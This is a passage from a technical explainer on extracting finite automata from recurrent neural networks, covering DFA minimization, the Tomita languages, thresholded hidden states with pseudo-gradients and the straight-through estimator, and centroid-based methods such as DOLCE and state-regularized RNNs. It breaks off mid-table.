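# Training recurrent networks with discrete hidden states so that automata can be extracted

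## Automata, recurrent networks and what exact extraction requires

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its hidden state, a vector of real numbers that summarizes everything read so far. A finite automaton also processes a sequence symbol by symbol, but its memory is much simpler. It is always in one state from a fixed list, and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Theorists in the 1950s formalized finite automata partly as a model of early neural networks, as Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) recount in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*.

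Automaton extraction means rewriting a trained recurrent network as such a table. People can read the table, and standard algorithms can compare two tables or search one for errors, which is very hard to do with a matrix of learned weights. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, and it scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction procedure found within seconds that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

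Most extraction methods search a trained network for an automaton. Another line of work, dating to 1993, trains the network so that its hidden state can take only a few distinct values, and the automaton can then be read directly from the network.

### Deterministic finite automata

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has five parts: a finite alphabet of symbols, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each pair of state and symbol. To process a string (a finite sequence of symbols), the DFA begins in the start state and follows one transition per symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. The set of strings that a DFA accepts is the language it recognizes, and a language is regular if some DFA recognizes it.

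Take the language of all strings of 0s and 1s that never contain "000". To decide whether a string belongs, it is enough to keep track of how many 0s the string currently ends in, and of whether "000" has already occurred. That needs four states:

| State | Meaning | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z0 (start) | no trailing 0 | z1 | z0 | yes |
| z1 | one trailing 0 | z2 | z0 | yes |
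| z2 | two trailing 0s | dead | z0 | yes |
| dead | "000" has occurred | dead | dead | no |

On the string 10010 the automaton passes through z0, z1, z2, z0 and z1, and accepts. On 100010 it passes through z0, z1 and z2, enters the dead state on the third 0 and stays there, so it rejects.

Larger automata can accept exactly the same language. Suppose a fifth state, z0′, duplicates z0. The automaton enters z0′ on a 1 from z1 or z2, leaves it for z1 on a 0, and stays in it on a 1. Minimization removes the duplicate by merging states from which the automaton accepts the same continuations. A standard procedure starts with two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states, and splits a group whenever two of its members go to different groups on the same symbol. Here the accepting group is z0, z0′, z1 and z2. On a 0, z2 goes to the dead state while the others go to accepting states, so z2 splits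 off. Then z1 splits off, because a 0 now takes it to z2's group. The remaining two states, z0 and z0′, both go to z1 on a 0 and stay within their own group on a 1, so they merge, which restores the four-state table.

Those four states cannot be merged any further. The DFA accepts after reading "00" from z0 but rejects after reading it from z1, and it accepts after reading "0" from z1 but rejects after reading it from z2. Every regular language has one smallest DFA, unique up to the names of its states, and minimization does not change which strings are accepted, including untested ones.

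The "000" language is the fourth of the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages over two symbols that most of this literature uses as its test set:

| Tomita language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s has an odd run of 0s after it | 5 |
| 4 | no "000" | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
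| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of them possibly absent | 5 |

The counts include the dead state where there is one. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) attributes the set's popularity to the fact that researchers know the correct DFA for each language and can check an extracted one against it. Languages 1, 2 and 7 contain very few of the possible strings, while 5 and 6 contain a large share. All seven need only a few states, so success on them is weak evidence about languages that need hundreds.

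### The recurrent update

A recurrent network computes its hidden state by applying one function over and over:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the input symbol at step t, coded as a vector, and h_t is the hidden state after that symbol. In the simplest version, f multiplies h_{t-1} and x_t by learned matrices, adds the results and applies tanh to each entry, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To classify strings, the network adds an output layer that maps the last hidden state to "accept" or "reject". The network closely resembles a DFA, with f corresponding to the transition function and the output layer to the accepting set. Weiss and her co-authors observe that such a network is already a deterministic state machine, though possibly one with infinitely many states.

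Two refinements of the simple network dominate in practice. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) computes a candidate for the new hidden state and then mixes it with the old one, entry by entry, in proportions that the network learns:

```
h_t = z_t ⊙ candidate_t + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t-1}
```

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and z_t, the update gate, is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that depends on x_t and h_{t-1}. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a second vector, the cell state c_t, which it carries forward alongside h_t:

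```
c_t = forget_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + input_t ⊙ candidate_t
h_t = output_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)
```

The tanh keeps h_t between −1 and 1, but nothing bounds c_t. If the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate all equal 1 in some entry, that entry of the cell state grows by one at every step, and the LSTM is counting. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) reports that trained LSTMs do set aside particular entries as counters, whereas a GRU of finite precision remains a finite-state device. (Strictly, a counter held as an ordinary 32-bit number stops increasing at about 16.8 million, so the LSTM's count is unbounded only for strings of realistic length.)

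*State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) uses "memory-less" to describe networks such as the GRU, which carry forward only h_t. Training that confines a GRU's hidden state to a few points therefore confines everything the GRU carries forward. In an LSTM, the same constraint on the hidden state leaves the cell state free, so a table built from h_t alone can miss part of what determines the next step.

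### Post-training quantization and its weakness

The usual way to extract an automaton from a trained network is post-training quantization. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) use this method in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They run the trained network on many strings and store every hidden state it passes through. They then use k-means to group these vectors into K clusters of nearby points, and each cluster becomes an automaton state. For each cluster and symbol, they count which clusters the network moved to next and keep only the most frequent move. Finally, they minimize the resulting automaton.

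The weakness is that the analyst chooses the clusters. If K is too small, two groups of hidden states that behave differently share one cluster, and the same symbol appears to lead from that cluster to two different ones, although the network's update is deterministic. The majority rule then hides the conflict. Grids have the same problem. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which divides the space of N units into q^N cells, and followed the network from cell to cell. In their worked example, with two units and q = 3, the network visited six of the nine cells, and the six-state machine recognized the "000" language. With a harder language, q = 3, 6 and 8 gave three different minimized DFAs from one network. All three classified the whole training set correctly, but only the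 smallest was the automaton that had generated it. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), there is still no known method for choosing the resolution, so practitioners try several values.

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, took this objection furthest. By the standard definition, two states of a machine are the same if every possible future input leads to the same outputs from both, and states that are close together in space may not meet this condition. Kolen gave an example of a network with three hidden units in which a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 began to give different outputs after seven steps and had spread over the network's whole range by the fiftieth. Such a network will eventually split any cell, however fine the partition. He concluded that "it is the researcher's bias" that makes a dynamical system equivalent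 to a finite automaton.

He constructed his network rather than training it, and he did not estimate how often trained networks behave like it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran experiments in 2017 that suggest they seldom do on the Tomita languages. They started networks from many random hidden states and found that extraction was largely insensitive to the starting state. They also found that some extracted DFAs classified long strings better than the networks they came from.

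An automaton extracted from a network can match the target language more closely than the network does. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state automaton. On random strings of length 1,000, the networks misclassified 4.59% on average, while the smallest consistent DFAs extracted from them misclassified 0.02%. The DFAs must therefore have disagreed with their networks on more than 4% of these strings. Such accuracy is useful for recovering the language, but it does not establish that the DFA describes the network. If the purpose is to find the network's mistakes, an extraction that corrects them has failed.

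Weiss and her co-authors use the network to refine the partition. They begin with a single cell and split it only when a concrete string shows that the partition is too coarse. On the Tomita languages, this recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each network. But the hidden state can still take more values than anyone can check, and they state that agreement between their final partition and their final DFA does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network.

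### A finite set that is also small

Exact extraction requires an automaton that gives the same output as the network on every string. Such an automaton exists if a memory-less network has a finite set S of hidden states that contains the initial state h_0 and is closed under the transition function f, meaning that f(s, x) is in S for every s in S and every symbol x. The automaton's states are the elements of S, its start state is h_0, its transitions are given by f, and its accepting states are those that the network's output layer accepts. The network and the automaton both start at h_0, and if both are at s after some number of symbols, both move to f(s, x) on the next symbol x. They therefore agree on strings of every length, and no test set is needed. If a hidden state only lands near a point of S, the condition is not met, and exactness needs a separate argument.

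*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a 2023 text on the theory of language models, gives a small example. The network has two hidden units that start at 0, and a threshold sets each one to exactly 0 or 1 at every step. Reading an "a" sets the first unit to 1, reading a "b" sets the second to 1, and neither ever returns to 0. The hidden state can only be (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1). Evaluating f once for each state and letter, eight times in all, gives the full transition table of an automaton that tracks which of the two letters have occurred.

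Every network on a real computer formally meets the condition already, because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, state that a network with D hidden units at k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) cites a matching theorem for networks that assign probabilities to strings. But even a modest network of 100 units at 32 bits has 2^3200 possible hidden states, a number with 964 digits. Minimization might in principle reduce the automaton to a readable size, but it requires the full transition table first.

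Keeping only the hidden states that the network reaches can still leave too many to extract a complete automaton. Weiss and her co-authors used the coarsest possible grid, with two intervals per unit, but even their smallest network had 2^50 cells. After 1,000 seconds the search had not produced a complete DFA. The partial automata often had over 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000. They agreed with the network on more than 99% of the strings they covered, but the researchers suspected that the grid was fine enough to give each hidden state its own cell. An automaton like that would be closer to a record of the network's runs than to a description of its rule. In an ordinary network the hidden states can also drift as strings grow longer, so the search may keep reaching new cells.

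So S has to be small as well as finite, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so. Das and Mozer point out in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that when quantization comes after training, the learning takes no account of it. Discretizing during training makes the finite set part of the learning, and researchers have tried four main ways of doing this.

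- **Thresholds.** After every symbol the network replaces each hidden unit's value with one of two fixed numbers, as in the design by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*.
- **Centroids.** The network learns a short list of points in hidden-state space and moves its hidden state onto one of them, or towards them, at each step, which is the method of Wang, Lawrence and Niepert.
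- **Noise and penalties.** The update rule stays as it is, but random disturbances or extra terms in the training objective favour hidden states that gather in tight clusters; *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that automaton states appear under noise without any artificial quantization.
- **A relaxed automaton.** Training works directly on a transition table whose entries are probabilities, and pushes them towards 0 and 1 until each state and symbol has a single next state.

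## Thresholding the hidden state during training

Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) introduced the threshold method in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*. They report that ordinary recurrent networks formed neat clusters of hidden states while learning a regular language, but that the clusters became unstable on longer strings. To address this, they applied thresholds during training as well as afterwards.

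### Drift in networks with analog states

They started from a second-order network. Its update multiplies the input symbol by the hidden state, where the simple recurrent network adds the two. For strings of 0s and 1s this comes down to having two weight matrices, W[0] and W[1], and letting each symbol select the matrix for its step:

```
h_i(t) = σ( Σ_j W[x_t]_ij · h_j(t−1) )
```

Here h_i(t) is the value of hidden unit i after t symbols, x_t is the current symbol, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The arrangement resembles the transition table of a DFA, which has one column of next states for each symbol. Hidden unit h_0 also serves as the output, and its value should be close to 1 at the end of a string in the language and close to 0 otherwise.

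Zeng and colleagues trained such networks on Tomita languages 1, 4, 5 and 7 and on a model vending machine, which accepts a sequence of coins if they total more than 30 cents. Each training set held 100 to 300 random strings, with a maximum length between 10 and 20. Four or five hidden units were enough, and training took fewer than 500 epochs (passes through the training set). During training, the hidden states formed clusters, and each symbol moved the network from one cluster to another. K-means clustering followed by minimization recovered the correct automata, with K set generously at around 20.

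The clusters broke down on strings longer than those used in training. In the researchers' main example, a network with four hidden units learned Tomita 4 from 100 strings of up to 15 symbols. They then ran it on strings of up to 50 symbols and plotted two of the hidden units against each other at every step. After about the fifteenth symbol, the points left their clusters and moved towards the middle of the plot, until the clusters were indistinguishable. The same happened in 14 of 15 trained networks, a count that excludes the vending machine because it accepts every long string and so gives the network nothing to remember. This is evidence that drift was common in these small networks, but weaker evidence of how fast it proceeds, because the conference paper gives only plots and a statement that accuracy fell substantially, with no distances or error rates.

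Drift can arise even in a single unit, for example one that should keep its value when it reads a certain symbol but has learned the update h ← σ(3h − 1.5). If the unit starts at 0.9, it moves to 0.77, 0.69 and 0.64, and after ten such symbols it is at 0.518. If it starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.482 after ten symbols. The two values are still easy to tell apart after two or three symbols, so training on short strings does little to correct the weights, but after thirty symbols they are practically equal. The update h ← σ(10h − 5) would have kept them apart indefinitely, near 0.99 and 0.01, so sigmoid networks can have stable states even though training on short strings does not require them.

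When the researchers trained a network as usual and added thresholds afterwards, its accuracy on the training set fell from 100% to 85%, and accuracy fell further on longer strings. Some hidden states landed on the wrong side of a threshold, so the network continued from the wrong state.

### Thresholds in the feedback path

In the discretized network each hidden unit has two values. The sigmoid value h is computed as before. A copy s takes one of two numbers, and only the copy goes back into the network at the next step:

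```
h_i(t) = σ( Σ_j W[x_t]_ij · s_j(t−1) )
s_i(t) = 0.8 if h_i(t) ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0.2
```

The low value is 0.2 because a unit at 0 would have no influence on the next step. The network starts with s_0 at 0.8 and every other unit at 0.2, so it accepts the empty string. It accepts a longer string if h_0 is above 0.5 after the last symbol.

The sigmoid matters only for training, because σ(a) is at least 0.5 exactly when a is at least 0. The trained network therefore gives the same answers if it applies the threshold directly to the weighted sum. In the one-unit example, thresholding stops the drift without any change to the weights. The update takes 0.8 to σ(0.9) = 0.71, which the threshold returns to 0.8, and takes 0.2 to 0.29, which the threshold returns to 0.2.

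### The pseudo-gradient

Training adjusts each weight according to how the error would change if the weight changed slightly. The error on a string of length L is

```
E = ½ (h_0(L) − T)²
```

where T is 1 for strings in the language and 0 for the rest. The difficulty lies in the copies. A slight change in a weight changes h slightly, but s stays at 0.8 or 0.2 unless h happens to cross 0.5. The derivative of s is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an exact calculation would credit or blame the weights only for what they did at the last symbol.

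Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Discrete Recurrent Neural Networks for Grammatical Inference*, give the substitute rule in full. Take one particular weight, W[n]_lm, which connects unit m to unit l when the symbol is n. Let a_i(t) be the weighted sum inside the sigmoid, and let D_i(t) be the pseudo-derivative of h_i(t) with respect to that weight. Then

```
D_i(0) = 0
D_i(t) = σ′(a_i(t)) · ( Σ_j W[x_t]_ij · D_j(t−1)  +  [i = l and x_t = n] · s_m(t−1) )
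change in W[n]_lm = −α · (h_0(L) − T) · D_0(L)
```

The square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and α is the learning rate. Inside the large parentheses, the first term is the weight's effect through earlier hidden states, and the second is its direct effect at step t. The first term uses D_j(t−1) where an exact formula would use the derivative of s_j(t−1), which is zero. The calculation therefore combines the thresholded values of the hidden state with the slope of the smooth function.

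The justification for the pseudo-gradient is local. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is slightly above 0, and the error would be lower if the unit switched to its low value. The threshold function is flat there, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the sum. The sigmoid slopes upward, which correctly indicates that the sum should decrease. Its slope is 0.25 at the threshold and only 0.018 at a weighted sum of 4, so the size of the pseudo-gradient also indicates how close the sum is to the threshold. The researchers call the pseudo-gradient a "heuristic hint", which is fair because it can point the wrong way.

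The pseudo-derivative can move a weight in the wrong direction, even in a network with one unit, one input symbol and one weight w. Suppose the unit starts at s = 0.8 and reads the symbol twice, and the target is to accept. Any positive w gives the right answer. If w is −2, the first weighted sum is −1.6 and s drops to 0.2; the second is −0.4, h is 0.40, and the network rejects. The true derivative of h with respect to w is 0.048, so raising w slightly would raise h. The pseudo-derivative, however, is −0.006, so training lowers w. The error comes from the term for the first reading, which is computed as if a lower w would push s below 0.2, although 0.2 is already its lowest possible value. Repeated updates settle near w = −2.7, where the pseudo-derivative is zero and the network still rejects.

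The 1993 experiments used networks with more units and many different strings, which give training more ways around such a trap. But the rule does not guarantee that a step will reduce the error, and its usefulness has to be tested by experiment.

### States, stability and training time

Thresholding worked well in experiments on small languages. A network of N two-valued units has at most 2^N hidden states, so the four units used for Tomita 4 allow 16. Hidden states that no string reaches from the starting state never affect an output, so they can be left out of the automaton. Zeng and colleagues found that their trained network used six hidden states. Applying both symbols to each one gave a six-state machine, which minimized to the correct four-state DFA. In the later paper, a network trained on a ten-state machine used 15 hidden states, and these also reduced to the correct automaton.

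The surplus points are harmless, and the architecture may make some of them necessary. Each unit thresholds a weighted sum, so it can only separate previous states with a linear boundary. For example, no single unit can go high exactly when two others differ. A network with N units therefore cannot implement every transition table on its 2^N points, and it may need more points than the smallest DFA has states. The extracted machines were still much smaller than those k-means had produced from the analog networks, and extracting them did not require choosing K.

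Thresholding makes drift impossible. The hidden state is always one of the same few points, however long the string, and the set is closed under the update, as exact extraction requires. The researchers claim that a network which has learned the state machine will classify strings of every length correctly. But a network can fit all its training strings with the wrong automaton, and its mistakes are then as stable as correct answers would have been. Even in that case, the automaton can be inspected.

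Discretized networks took on average only 30% more epochs to train than analog ones. However, training of an analog network stopped once the error on every string was below 0.2, whereas a discretized network had to reach zero error on the whole training set. The 30% therefore reflects both the difficulty of training and the difference in stopping criteria. Results also varied considerably around this average. In the Tomita 4 example, with the same training set and network size, the discretized network finished in 27 epochs and the analog one in 52.

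A remaining concern is that a unit with two values can store less than a unit with a continuous range. Zeng and colleagues reply that an analog network soon loses its extra capacity if its clusters merge. They concede that a stable analog network may have more capacity in theory, but prefer a stable discrete network to an unstable analog one. This is a good answer for regular languages, which need only a finite number of states. Context-free languages, such as the set of correctly balanced brackets, need unbounded memory, so for these they added an external stack of discrete symbols. The value of one hidden unit determines at each step whether the network pushes the current symbol, pops the top one or leaves the stack alone.

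### The objection to thresholds and the straight-through estimator

Das and Mozer, who developed a rival method in the same period, object in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that quantization makes the error surface flat in the neighbourhood of any given set of weights and discontinuous elsewhere. Gradient descent then does not apply, they argue, and only heuristics are left. (They also tested a rigidly quantized network of this kind, and it generalized less well than their own.)

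Their description of the error surface is nearly right. A small change in the weights usually leaves every s unchanged, so the error can vary only through the analog value h_0 at the last symbol. A slightly larger change flips one unit at some point in the string, after which the network follows a different path and the output may jump. Zeng and his co-authors did not dispute this, and it was why they invented the pseudo-gradient. The disagreement is over how much is lost by using a heuristic.

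Since then the heuristic has become standard practice. *A learning algorithm for multi-layer perceptrons with hard-limiting threshold units* (Goodman and Zeng, 1994) applied it to networks without recurrence and argued that the pseudo-gradient always points downhill when there is one hidden layer. This does not settle the recurrent case, because a recurrent network reading 15 symbols is equivalent to a 15-layer network whose layers share their weights. The one-unit example fails because its two steps share w and their contributions conflict.

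The idea got its current name two decades after the first paper. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, call it the straight-through estimator and credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They do not cite the 1993 work. The simplest form of the estimator treats the threshold as the identity function when it passes the gradient back, so the factor σ′ disappears. Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying by the slope of the sigmoid, as in the 1993 work, but got better results without it.

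Bengio and his co-authors tested on images of handwritten digits, using a network in which 2,000 binary units switched parts of the computation on and off. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, against 1.60% for the best of three conventional baselines. Only one layer was binary, so the result is weak evidence about a threshold applied at every symbol of a long string. They acknowledge that the estimator is biased, meaning that on average it differs from the true gradient, and that its sign is guaranteed to be right for a single layer but not for several.

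*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives a clearer account of where the bias comes from. According to the paper, using the slope of a smooth function F approximates the true gradient of a noisy network, provided that F is the cumulative distribution function of some random variable (the function that gives the probability that the variable falls below any given point). The sigmoid is the cumulative distribution function of the logistic distribution. The 1993 rule can therefore be read as an approximate gradient for a network that adds logistic noise before every threshold, although the network it trains has no noise.

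On this view, the choice of substitute matters, and experimental evidence supports this. *Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) tested networks whose binary units were actually random. A popular straight-through variant, whose slope did not match the units' noise, severely reduced the accuracy of the estimated gradient.

The straight-through estimator is still used despite these objections. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) treats the error as piecewise constant, as Das and Mozer did, and describes the estimator as an empirically effective heuristic. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) defends the estimator's bias, arguing that optimization needs a useful descent direction but does not require an unbiased gradient.

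The estimator also extends to choices among more than two options, which a network needs to pick one state from a list. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) gives a version in which the network samples one option and passes the gradient back through a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. The softmax has a temperature, usually set to 1 here, which controls how sharply it favours the highest score. The gradient is still biased, because the calculation treats the sampling step as if it were the identity. In the related scheme of the 2026 simulation paper, which adds random noise to the scores, a lower temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient vary more from sample to sample.

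Researchers still train recurrent networks with binary parts, mostly to save memory and energy. Binary weights alone do not help with extraction. For example, *HadamRNN* (2025) uses the straight-through estimator to learn a recurrent matrix from a vector of +1s and −1s, but its hidden state stays real-valued and is not restricted to a finite set of points.

*BEP* (Colombo, Pittorino and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the 1993 design. It trains recurrent networks whose weights and hidden values are all +1 or −1, without using the straight-through estimator. The algorithm works backwards from the correct answer to calculate a pattern of +1s and −1s that each layer should have produced, then makes small changes to integer counters whose signs are the weights. Only units whose weighted sum is near the threshold pass the signal back. The sigmoid's slope had a similar but smoother effect in the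 1993 design, giving units near the threshold more influence.

On test data, these recurrent networks were on average 10.57 percentage points more accurate than binary networks trained with the straight-through estimator. The inventors made this comparison themselves, on classification benchmarks, so the result may not carry over to regular languages. If it does, the training rule causes some of the accuracy loss in discrete networks, and a better rule could recover it. Colombo and his co-authors wanted efficient hardware and extracted no automata. Extracting them from networks of practical size would also take much more work than it did in 1993, since even a hundred two-valued units allow about 10^30 hidden states.

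## Pulling the hidden state towards learned centroids

A threshold acts on each hidden unit separately, so every added unit doubles the number of possible hidden states. Centroid methods instead move the whole hidden state, after every symbol, onto or towards one of a small set of learned points called centroids. If the state always lands exactly on a centroid, a network with 50 centroids has at most 50 hidden states, however many units it has. The centroids can also lie anywhere in the space, while thresholds allow only the corners of a cube.

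Moving a hidden state all the way to the nearest centroid is a step function, so it causes the same gradient problem as a threshold. Centroid methods avoid this by replacing the hidden state with a weighted average of all the centroids, in which better matches count for more. A single parameter controls how much the best match dominates.

### A discrete state plus noise

Das and Mozer describe the early version of this idea, DOLCE (dynamic on-line clustering and state extraction), in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*. DOLCE adds a clustering module after the hidden layer of an ordinary second-order recurrent network. At each step, the usual update produces a candidate hidden state u, which the module turns into a new hidden state h. The network uses only h for its output and for the next update.

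The formula for h comes from an assumption about why hidden states scatter. Das and Mozer suppose that the task needs a finite set of true states, m_1 to m_k, and that each candidate u is one of these plus some noise caused by inaccurate weights. They take the noise to be Gaussian, so that the candidates form a bell-shaped cloud around each true state, and they expect the clouds to shrink as the weights improve. Together these assumptions give a probability density for the candidates, a mixture of k Gaussians:

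```
p(u) = Σ_i q_i · N_i(u)
N_i(u) = (2πσ_i²)^(−H/2) · exp( −|u − m_i|² / (2σ_i²) )
```

Here H is the number of hidden units, and σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise around m_i (not the sigmoid function of the previous section). The prior q_i is the probability that the true state is m_i before the module takes u into account. The priors sum to 1.

The module then has to infer the true state from the noisy one. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each true state once the network has computed u:

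```
P(i | u) = q_i · N_i(u) / Σ_j q_j · N_j(u)
```

The most probable true state would be the natural choice for h, but choosing it outright is a step function. DOLCE uses a soft version of that choice, the average of the true states weighted by their posterior probabilities:

```
h = Σ_i P(i | u) · m_i
```

The Gaussian noise is a modelling assumption. A recurrent network is deterministic, so the same string always produces the same deviation from m_i, and the deviation depends on the network's previous state. The assumption still gives the module a smooth formula with a sensible limit, since the average approaches a single centroid as the noise goes to zero.

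### Removing centroids that the task does not need

The number of centroids k limits the number of automaton states, so the network cannot learn the task if k is too small. Das and Mozer therefore start with more centroids than they expect to need and let training remove the surplus. If training fails to reach zero error on the training set, k may have been too small, and they can start again with a larger k.

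The removal works through the priors. The weights, the centroids, the standard deviations and the priors are all parameters, and gradient descent adjusts them together to reduce a cost with two parts:

```
cost = E + λ · ( −Σ_i q_i ln q_i )
```

The training loss is E, the squared difference between the network's output and the correct answer at the end of a string, plus λ times the entropy of the priors, which measures how evenly they are spread. The entropy is ln 10, about 2.30, with ten equal priors, 1.39 with four equal priors and six at zero, and 0 with a single centroid in use. Training can therefore lower the loss by shifting prior probability away from a centroid, as long as E rises by less than λ times the drop in entropy. Das and Mozer chose λ separately for each language by quick experiments, aiming for runs that converged.

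A low prior weakens a centroid's pull. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has centroids at 0 and 1, σ is 0.5 for both, and the candidate is 0.6. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the centroid at 1 is 0.60. If its prior is 0.1 and the other's is 0.9, the posterior falls to 0.14, although the candidate is still nearer to 1.

This effect fades as the noise shrinks. With the same unequal priors and σ at 0.1, the posterior probability of the centroid at 1 is 0.9996. So a centroid with a small prior can still attract every hidden state near it late in training. It drops out completely only if its prior falls towards zero faster than the noise does, or if hidden states no longer come near it. Anyone extracting an automaton from such a network should therefore count the centroids that strings reach, because counting only those with large priors could leave out a state.

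### Tying the noise to the training error

DOLCE strengthens the pull as the error E falls during training. It writes each variance σ_i² as its own positive number divided by a shared factor β, which is proportional to 1/E. At the start the error is large, so the Gaussians are wide and overlap, and h is a blend of many centroids. As the error falls, β grows, the Gaussians narrow, and h moves closer to a single centroid. The rationale is that a low error suggests the weights have become accurate, so the assumed noise should be small.

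The table shows this process for a candidate of 0.3, with centroids again at 0 and 1, equal priors and, for simplicity, σ² equal to E. The last column is the slope of h with respect to u, which multiplies the gradient during backpropagation through this step.

| Training error E | σ | New hidden state h | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
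| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000002 |

In the last row, h is practically at the centroid and the slope has almost vanished, so the error surface is as flat as a thresholded network's. DOLCE reaches this flat surface only at the end of training, when few errors remain to correct, whereas a thresholded network has it from the first epoch. DOLCE thus avoids the problem that Das and Mozer themselves raised about thresholds. However, a network whose Gaussians narrow too soon could stop learning with errors still in place. Das and Mozer tried several schedules for narrowing the Gaussians and report that DOLCE seemed robust to the choice.

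The first row shows that a weak pull can make drift worse. At σ = 1, the module moves the candidate from 0.3 to 0.45, closer to the midpoint between the centroids. Suppose that the ordinary update leaves the hidden state unchanged. Then 0.3 becomes 0.45, 0.49 and soon almost 0.5. Every other starting value also converges to 0.5, so the network loses the information about which state it was in. At σ = 0.25, the value goes from 0.3 to 0.04 and then settles near 0.0003, while a hidden state that starts above 0.5 settles equally close to 1. The module keeps the two states apart by itself only if σ is below 0.5, half the distance between the centroids. If σ is larger, the ordinary update has to be steep enough to counteract the pull towards the midpoint.

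In the limit of zero error, each hidden state is exactly one of the centroids, and the network meets the condition for exact extraction. (If the Gaussians have different widths, the state becomes the centroid with the smallest distance relative to its width, which may not be the nearest.) But training only approaches this limit, and whether it can get close depends on the data. Das and Mozer assume that every training example is labelled correctly, and they restarted any run whose error did not go to zero. If some strings are mislabelled, or the answers cannot be predicted perfectly, E stays above zero and the schedule never removes all the noise.

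They met such a case when they applied DOLCE to records of software development, where each symbol stands for an operation and the network predicts the next one. They expected that no small automaton could describe these noisy records. Even so, they report predictions at least three times more accurate than those of a recurrent network without clustering. They call the result initial and give no details, so it is only weak evidence that pulling hidden states together can improve predictions even when the states never become fully discrete.

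The mixture model was one of two clustering modules they tried. The other uses Forgy's algorithm, an older method that finds both the number of clusters and their boundaries. It groups the hidden states without regard to the network's errors. The mixture model, whose centroids move to reduce those errors, did better. Das and Mozer (1998), in *Dynamic Online Clustering and State Extraction*, call the two versions DOLCEu (unsupervised) and DOLCEs (supervised) and report that both generalized better than earlier networks. However, the 1993 results are only classification errors on the Tomita languages, with no extracted automata to compare with the correct ones.

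### State-regularized networks

A quarter-century later, Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a simpler version of the same mechanism for modern networks such as the GRU and the LSTM. They name the thresholded network of Zeng and colleagues as the closest earlier work and do not cite DOLCE.

Their network also computes a candidate first. In a GRU, u_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), where f is the usual GRU update. The network then compares u_t with k learned centroids, m_1 to m_k, and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

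```
α_i = exp(score_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(score_j / τ)

dot product:  score_i = u_t · m_i
distance:     score_i = −|u_t − m_i|
```

The temperature τ, which sets how sharply the softmax favours the highest score, plays the part that the noise level plays in DOLCE.

The network can form the new hidden state from the weights in two ways. It can treat the weights as probabilities, draw one centroid at random and set h_t to it, or it can set h_t to the weighted average of the centroids, h_t = Σ_i α_i m_i.

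With distance weights, the same centroids at 0 and 1 and candidate of 0.3 give scores of −0.3 and −0.7 at temperature 1. Their exponentials are 0.741 and 0.497, so the centroid at 1 gets a weight of 0.497/1.238, or 0.40, and the new hidden state is 0.40. At temperature 0.1, the scores are −3 and −7, the exponentials are 0.0498 and 0.0009, and the new state is 0.02. If the network samples a centroid instead, it sets the state to 1 in about 40% of cases at temperature 1 and about 2% at temperature 0.1, and to 0 otherwise.

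The dot product behaves differently on this example:

| Rule | Weight on centroid i is proportional to | New state, soft setting | New state, sharp setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOLCE, equal priors | exp(−distance² / 2σ²) | 0.45 (σ = 1) | 0.00 (σ = 0.1) |
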